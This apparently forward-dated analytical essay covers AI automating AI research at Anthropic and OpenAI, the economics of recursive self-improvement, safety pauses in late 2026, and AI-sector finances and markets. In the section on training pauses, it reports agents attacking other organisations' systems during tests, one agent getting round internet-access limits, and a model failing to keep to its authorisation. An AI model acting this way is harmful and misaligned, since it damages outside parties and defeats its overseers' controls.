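Anthropic has published the most figures on this. It says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, a more cautious claim than the "pretty much 100%" that one of its managers gave in January. It also says that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February.

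The 26% comes from a scale with levels from 0, for work without AI, to 5, for work that AI does with no human involvement. "Leading" is level 4, at which Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic made the estimate:

1. It took about 15,000 research tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents for July.
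2. It sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories, of which 378 were at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI they used.
4. A separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

No category reached level 5, though more than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI. Nobody outside the company has repeated the exercise, and Claude's ratings of its own work may be generous. The rise from 1% to 26% may also look more sudden than it was. If many kinds of task had been just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in the model could have raised them all to that level at once.

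OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September, when it said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that a person still had to step in on over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The modest title of intern is fair, because choosing which task to do is a large part of research.

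### How much faster is the research?

Code is only an input to research, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. Anthropic's contributors did merge about eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), an analysis by a METR researcher with whom some of his colleagues disagree, estimates what that was worth. In his simplest model, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking and planning experiments:

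U = Mᵝ

U is the increase in a researcher's total output, M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or 2.8. Kwa found that U hardly changes if code and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other, but changes more if the code is worth less. AI tends to write longer code for the same purpose, and developers in METR's 2025 experiment may have written 1.8 times as many lines when they used it. Dividing M by 1.8 lowers it to 4.4 and U to 2.1. Researchers also use AI to write code they would never have bothered with before, such as a program that draws a diagram of their own project. Kwa's best guess for U is about 2.5.

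Research also needs computing power for experiments, and AI does not add chips. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If each researcher produces 2.8 times as much with the same chips, research goes about 1.8 times as fast (2.8^0.55). This is how Anthropic's staff could produce so much more code while the company said in April 2026 that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace. It added that the gains were mainly in engineering rather than research judgement.

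In its newer November report, which led AI Futures to bring its forecast forward, METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. AI contributed a factor of about 1.7, so AI alone had not yet doubled it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also saw no serious obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but said its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

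Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls. Users of its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Under Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold productivity gain would make research almost four times as fast, about double METR's central estimate for the whole acceleration. By the same formula, a 1.7-fold acceleration implies that researchers were between two and a half and three times as productive, close to Kwa's estimate for the spring. The formula may be wrong, but the employees may also have overestimated how much AI helped them, as the developers in METR's 2025 experiment did.

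METR had better access than any earlier outside investigator of these claims. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October METR saw training data and results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. METR concluded that staff used AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that publishing the details would help others go faster. Anthropic also has an interest in appearing to accelerate because it is preparing to sell shares, but METR did not dispute its claims, although it was free to do so.

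### Engineering without research judgement

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), by Peter Kirgis and colleagues, tested whether agents could do the remaining part of the job. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents could not have read the answers, because the papers were unpublished. The papers' original authors judged the results.

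The agents did all the engineering without help, but made no substantial progress on either question. This matches Anthropic's April account of where its gains lay. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors might judge a rival answer to their own question too harshly. The agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which passed only 8% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. Fable 5.2 passed five times as many, so somebody should repeat the test before drawing conclusions about November's models.

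Kirgis and colleagues' result matters because research has bottlenecks too. If an agent can run a hundred experiments overnight but a person must still decide which are worth running, that person limits the pace, much as reviewers did at the software company.

### When would the process sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, shows that faster research leads to ever-faster research only if each step in the feedback loop affects the next strongly enough. They measure these effects with elasticities, where a value of 0.5 means that a 10% increase in one quantity raises the next by about 5%.

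If a 10% improvement in AI raises research output by 5%, and 5% more research output makes the next AI 4% better, the elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4. The original 10% improvement then leads to further improvements of 4%, 1.6%, 0.6% and so on, which shrink towards zero and bring the total to nearly 17%. If the product were 1.1, the improvements would grow each time, from 10% to 11% to 12.1% and so on. Some of these elasticities will fall as the easy discoveries run out, so a product that starts above 1 may not stay there.

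In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues found in a rough calculation that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, but seemed to be getting stronger. METR's results on Anthropic, published two months later, don't settle whether it can. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why with a similar quantity, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this quantity is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. A laboratory could pass that point before anyone noticed an acceleration, or progress rapidly without ever reaching it. The doubling of Anthropic's pace could be the early stage of a self-sustaining process or a single large gain that then levels off. To tell them apart, METR would need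 to repeat its measurement on several generations of models.

A loop could also sustain itself without leading to general AI. Cunningham et al. allow that AI could keep improving on the benchmarks used in AI research while hardly improving at other valuable work. The freelance results are some evidence against this. Claude's score more than doubled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 on a test full of drawings, videos and sound recordings, which have little to do with training a language model. The evidence from ordinary workplaces is older, since the records in He et al. end in April 2026, before Anthropic had released any of the Fable models.

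## Training pauses and falling AI shares in the second half of 2026

AI can speed up AI research only while a laboratory continues its training runs and can pay for them. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work for safety reasons, and investors began to doubt that AI spending would pay off. These months are an early test of what happens to progress when enthusiasm weakens.

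### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Some of its agents had attacked another company's systems during a test in July. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations' systems too. The company wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

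OpenAI began a broader pause in September, after one of its agents got round limits on internet access. The Press Trust of India quoted the company's promise to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

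OpenAI must have resumed some of this work by the second half of November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. The release doesn't show when training restarted, since OpenAI may have done most of GPT-6.2's training before the pause.

The pauses were short relative to how fast AI was improving. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, losing two weeks leaves a company's models with a time horizon less than 10% shorter than they would otherwise have had. Losing the eight weeks between the September announcement and GPT-6.2 would make OpenAI's 30% shorter, but only if it learned nothing useful in that time. The field as a whole lost less, because rivals carried on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later.

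None of these decisions reflected doubt about AI's abilities. The companies stopped because their agents had become capable enough to do damage.

### Amodei's call to slow down together

On 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

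Mark Zuckerberg implied three days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

A coordinated slowdown would tend to keep the leading companies ahead. Anthropic was ahead of Meta at the time, so Amodei and Zuckerberg each favoured the policy that suited his company, though either may still be right.

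Anthropic's commitment has limits. In October it filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit evaluators but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. He says the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

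### Spending more than the business brings in

Spending on data centres kept rising during these months. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft put $207 billion into AI-related capital expenditure in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). They expected to spend another $232 billion in the fourth.

Free cash flow is the money a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion for the quarter, compared with plus $24.5 billion a year earlier. Amazon's and Meta's were negative too, and only Microsoft's stayed positive. All four companies were still highly profitable. To calculate profit, accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is used, whereas free cash flow subtracts the whole cost at once.

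The companies made up the difference by borrowing and by selling shares. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies issued about $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026. *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* (Ma, 2026) reports that in the last week of October, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. That Friday the rating agency S&P Global changed its outlook on Meta to negative. It expects Meta's free cash flow to stay below zero through 2028, with a shortfall of $71 billion in 2027, but Meta said it disagreed.

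On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell by 12–13%, their worst day on record, and the four companies together lost about $900 billion in market value.

The fall in share prices did not immediately change the companies' plans. Portfolio (2026), citing The Verge, reports that Alphabet and Amazon intend to spend considerably more in 2027. Microsoft spent almost $5 billion less than expected in the third quarter, but only because outside suppliers provided capacity late. UBS expects industry-wide AI capex to reach $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable (2026).

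### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. These figures come from unnamed people quoted in a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times (2026) republished.

On 29 September Axios had reported, also from unnamed sources, that the figure was near $70 billion. That was almost certainly wrong, because Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, later said that the company had ended the third quarter, one day after the report, with close to $50 billion. It is unclear how the mistake arose, but run rates are easy to inflate. OpenAI adds the value of active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that companies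 sometimes project a run rate from a single day. A company that averages $137 million a day has a run rate of $50 billion, but projecting from a single day of $192 million, perhaps just after a popular launch, would give $70 billion.

The Journal's sources largely blame the stagnation on GPT-6.2's poor reception, but OpenAI didn't release that model until the second half of November, so its reception can't explain the stagnation in October. Another possible reason is that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 and had no new flagship model to sell that month. If so, OpenAI lost a good deal of business by being cautious, and Anthropic has a practical reason for refusing to slow down alone.

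Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from accounts filed with the American securities regulator, though press reports have confused some of them. The company updated its prospectus on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Citing that filing, The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier.

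Revenue was also about 45% higher than in the second quarter. The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech’s strong earnings* (2026) mistakenly reported this as growth over a year, which made the slowdown look far worse than it was. Growth did slow, though, as Anthropic's first-half revenue of $16.3 billion implies that sales grew about two and a half times between the first and second quarters.

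Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The loss was mainly due to $5 billion of computing capacity that it bought on expensive short-term contracts because customers wanted more than it could supply. Computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion altogether. Portfolio reports computing costs of $17.5 billion, which would be more than Anthropic's revenue, but that figure appears to be the company's total operating expenses.

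Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, a poor measure of how the business was doing because most of the loss resulted from investors' enthusiasm. The company had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company's value rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules treat such an increase in what a company owes as a loss. This and similar changes accounted for $94.3 billion of the total and used no cash.

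The next table compares the two companies. The figures for Anthropic's cash and commitments come from the updated prospectus, as reported in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Recent revenue | About $50 billion annualised, end of November | $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion annualised |
| Money in hand, end of September | More than $130 billion | About $132 billion, before it sold shares to the public |
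| Commitments, mostly for computing | Around $750 billion by the end of the decade | $895 billion, half of it before the end of 2030 |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round | About $1.5 trillion at the price of its share sale |

Both companies have promised to spend far more than they take in. Spread evenly over the four years to the end of 2030, OpenAI's commitments would come to almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its annualised revenue. OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026. Its reserves would last almost three years at that rate, but its commitments suggest that the rate will rise. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September, about a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Neither company can meet its commitments from its own business unless its revenue keeps growing quickly.

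### Why AI shares fell

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, at $83 each. *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic's record IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81 billion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) puts the total at $93.5 billion, including extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. The shares rose 17% on their first day and fell 9% on their second. By 25 November they were well below $83, and by 3 December they were 45% above that price.

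The rest of the market was falling when Anthropic's shares began trading. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom*, reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3% and the broader S&P 500 fell 3.7%. It is unclear whether these figures are for Friday 20 November alone or for the whole week. By that Friday, Nvidia's shares had fallen 39% since 6 October.

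Doubts about returns were one cause, and they had some basis. Among the large cloud companies, only Microsoft and Amazon disclose their AI revenue. The Business Times puts it at $60 billion to $70 billion a year between them, compared with about $400 billion of capital spending in 2026. The equipment will earn money for several years and some of it isn't for AI, so this comparison is too harsh. But even if only three-quarters of the spending is for AI and the equipment lasts four years, the AI share still costs $75 billion a year before electricity and staff.

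Some of the industry's revenue also depends on its own investments. Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which fills its data centres with Nvidia's chips. If investors lose confidence in OpenAI, Nvidia could lose both the value of its stake and a customer.

The popularity of Google's AI-written answers also contributed to the record fall in Alphabet's shares. Growth in its search revenue slowed from 17% to 12%, partly because people were reading those answers, which earn Google less, instead of clicking on links.

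Higher interest rates also hurt AI shares. They make borrowing more expensive and reduce what distant profits are worth today. A $100 profit ten years from now is worth $68 today at an interest rate of 4%, but $61 at 5%, or 9% less. Companies that expect most of their profits far in the future therefore lose the most value. Investors were also worried about rising oil prices and the war in Iran.

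Opposition to data centres was another concern. Local opposition blocked or delayed about $200 billion of projects in the first half of 2026, according to the monitoring group Data Center Watch. The Democrats' victory in November's midterm elections made stricter regulation seem more likely, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

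Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, and the company had rehired him by the 25th. On 3 December he testified before the Senate Banking Committee, where he was accused of treating highly sensitive chips carelessly. The turmoil mattered beyond Nvidia because the company helps finance many of its customers.

Nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed. Nvidia's 8% fall on 4 December, for example, came the day after Huang's testimony and on the day investors reacted to OpenAI's flat revenue. The specialist cloud provider CoreWeave had lost more than 38% in the month to 23 October, after its own comments drew attention to the industry's debts, and the sharp falls in late October followed the large companies' results. Doubts about spending and debt therefore came before the election and Huang's resignation, though those events probably made the November falls worse. On 19 November,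 92% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell, so AI was probably not the only worry that day.

### What slower spending would do to progress

A lower share price affects AI research when a company needs new money and has to sell more shares to raise the same amount, or when shareholders force it to spend less. It doesn't reduce the computing power the company already has. Anthropic's shareholders have little power to force spending cuts, since a company controlled by its founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But any developer that can't raise enough money will eventually have to add computing power more slowly.

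Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what would then happen. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C. C is the compute used for training, and A is the factor by which better methods multiply its value. Researchers find better methods through experiments, which also need compute. After a short adjustment, methods improve at this rate:

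growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of E

E is the compute used for experiments, λ is how strongly extra experiments speed up discovery, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth here means the yearly change in the logarithm of a quantity. If training and experiments each keep the same share of total compute, the growth of C and A slows in proportion to the growth of total compute. Halving the growth of compute, from 5 times a year to 2.2 times, would then also halve the growth of time horizons.

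For this to hold, each tenfold increase in effective compute must multiply the horizon by the same amount. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. Ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted the results well, though the gains may have levelled off a little at the highest levels of compute. Two families of older models are limited evidence about the models of 2026.

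The researchers then applied their model to OpenAI's spending plans, as The Information reported them in 2025. Those plans implied that compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. The model therefore projected that an agent would first complete half of all month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents would reach an 80% success rate on tasks of that length seven years later than if the old trend had continued. If the levelling off in the test data is real, the delays would be even longer.

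The starting trend, in which horizons double about every seven months, has turned out to be too slow. Starting from GPT-5, horizons would have reached a working week in about September 2027, but GPT-6 Astra reached that length a year earlier. Epoch AI's figures show no matching jump in the growth of training compute, so something else must have helped, such as more reinforcement learning or AI's own contribution to research. The model assumes that a shortage of research labour never holds progress back, so in the model extra work by AI researchers cannot speed it up. If AI can find better methods without more chips, a shortage of money would slow progress less than the model predicts.

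The effect of slower compute growth depends on how fast methods improve. Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year and better methods contribute another factor of 3, close to earlier estimates. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. If compute growth falls to twofold a year and methods keep improving as before, effective compute grows sixfold a year, and the new pace is log 6 / log 15, or 66% of the old one. The last column shows the resulting doubling time for horizons, assuming it is now 3.6 months.

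| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from methods | Pace compared with before | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 100% | 3.6 months |
| 2 times | 3 times | 66% | 5.4 months |
| 2 times | 2 times | 51% | 7.0 months |
| 2 times | 1.6 times, as Whitfill's model implies | 43% | 8.4 months |

Even in the bottom row, horizons would grow from a working week to a working month in under a year and a half. The table assumes that gains from compute and methods multiply, that horizons keep responding to effective compute as they have so far, and that the change takes effect at once. The second row is probably too optimistic, because experiments need chips, and Gundlach and colleagues found that many improvements in methods help mainly at large scale.

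Compute growth could fall to 2 times a year without a crash. The computing power a dollar buys has been growing about 1.5 times a year, so a company could double its compute by spending about a third more. UBS's forecast implies that capex will grow by 40% in 2027 and 7% in 2028. If training budgets grew at the same rates, training compute would roughly double in 2027 and grow about 1.6 times in 2028. UBS does not think a general collapse in spending is likely, but spending would have to grow faster than it forecasts to keep compute growing fivefold a year.

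Any effects of the share falls would also take time to appear. Companies will be using chips they bought in 2026 for several years, and data centres already under construction will add more. A company that sells less than it expected may even have spare chips for research, as long as it can keep paying for them. METR's November results came too early to reflect any of these effects.

### Losing money on a technology that succeeds

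Investors can be right about a technology and still lose money on it. Britain's railway boom collapsed in 1847 and ruined thousands of investors, but the railways later transformed the economy. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies spent roughly $500 billion on networks. By 2001 only a few percent of the optical fibre they had laid in America was in use. WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of other companies collapsed, but the fibre now carries internet traffic. The Business Times, which compares both booms with AI, blames the losses on timing, because demand grew more slowly than investors had expected. Similarly, the makers of Lisp machines failed while XCON continued to configure orders.

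Investors can lose money even on a fast-growing company if they pay too much for its shares. At its listing, investors valued Anthropic at about 40 times its sales over the previous year. If its sales tripled in three years but investors then valued it at only 10 times sales, which is still high for most businesses, the company would be worth 25% less than at its listing.

Railway track and fibre-optic cable last for decades, so later owners could buy them cheaply from bankrupt companies and use them. An AI chip may be profitable for only two to five years, because newer chips do so much more. The buildings and power connections would outlast a crash, but much of the computing power would soon be obsolete. A crash could therefore slow AI research more than the fibre crash slowed the internet.

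Share prices also move too much to track the prospects for AGI. Gary Marcus wrote on 20 November that Anthropic was on pace for "one of the most embarrassing IPOs in history". Between 25 November and 3 December, Anthropic's shares rose by more than 45%. Nothing published in those eight days changed the evidence about AGI nearly as much. Other AI shares can fall even when the prospects for AGI improve. For example, if developers found a way to train models with a tenth of the chips, AGI might come sooner and Nvidia's shares might fall.

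*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical analysis, lists more reasons why shares are hard to interpret. AGI might make a company's products more valuable or replace them, and a government might take the profits. The analysis still argued that shares should have been behaving unusually if AGI was near, and that in 2023 they looked normal. That argument would be harder to make in late 2026, when one company that expects to build AGI sold shares at a valuation of 40 times its sales. But investors may pay such a price because they expect excellent software for programmers, not AGI.

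### Interest rates as a forecast

Interest rates might be better evidence than shares, because they don't depend on which company wins. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024). If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save today. If they expect it to kill everyone, they have no reason to save for afterwards. Either way, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings. The standard formula behind the argument is:

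r = ρ + θg + m

- r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation.
- ρ is how impatient people are.
- g is the expected growth in what they consume.
- θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer.
- m is the yearly chance of extinction.

With a time discount rate (ρ) of 1%, a multiplier on growth (θ) of 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, which some economists think AGI could bring, would give 31%. Chow and colleagues found in international data that real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. They concluded that markets were not expecting such AI soon.

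The 2023 analysis used the same reasoning. It called the one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI arriving within 20 years. A one-year rate is poor evidence for that, since the loan is repaid 19 years before that period ends. The 30-year rate of 1.6%, which the analysis also cites, is much more relevant.

Even long-term rates are weak evidence of whether lenders see a small chance of much faster growth. On the same assumptions, if everyone knew that growth would jump from 2% to 30% in five years, the real rate on a ten-year loan would be 17%, the average of five years at 3% and five at 31%. If they thought there was only a 50% chance of this, the rate would be about 7.7%, and with a 10% chance it would be 3.8%, less than one point above normal. A small chance has little effect because extra money matters less to people if they become rich, so lenders plan mostly for the future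 in which growth stays at 2%.

In late October 2026 the American government was paying just under 5% interest on ten-year loans, and the rate after inflation was presumably lower. If these invented numbers are roughly right, lenders thought explosive growth within five years was unlikely, though they may have given it a one-in-ten chance. A rise in rates would not necessarily mean that lenders had changed their minds, because inflation, war and heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies can also raise rates.

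In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI by measuring American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Under standard theory, long-term yields should have risen if each release had made AGI seem nearer. They typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under the same theory, this means investors had either lowered their forecasts of growth or decided that extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely.

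Another possible explanation is that people who fear AI will take their jobs save more, which lowers interest rates even if they think AGI is coming. The study also covers few releases, and other news moves bond yields in the same weeks. Its results are some evidence that bond investors did not see new models as steps towards an economic explosion, but they predate every model of 2025 and 2026. Those investors may also have been as slow to recognise AI's progress as the forecasters were.
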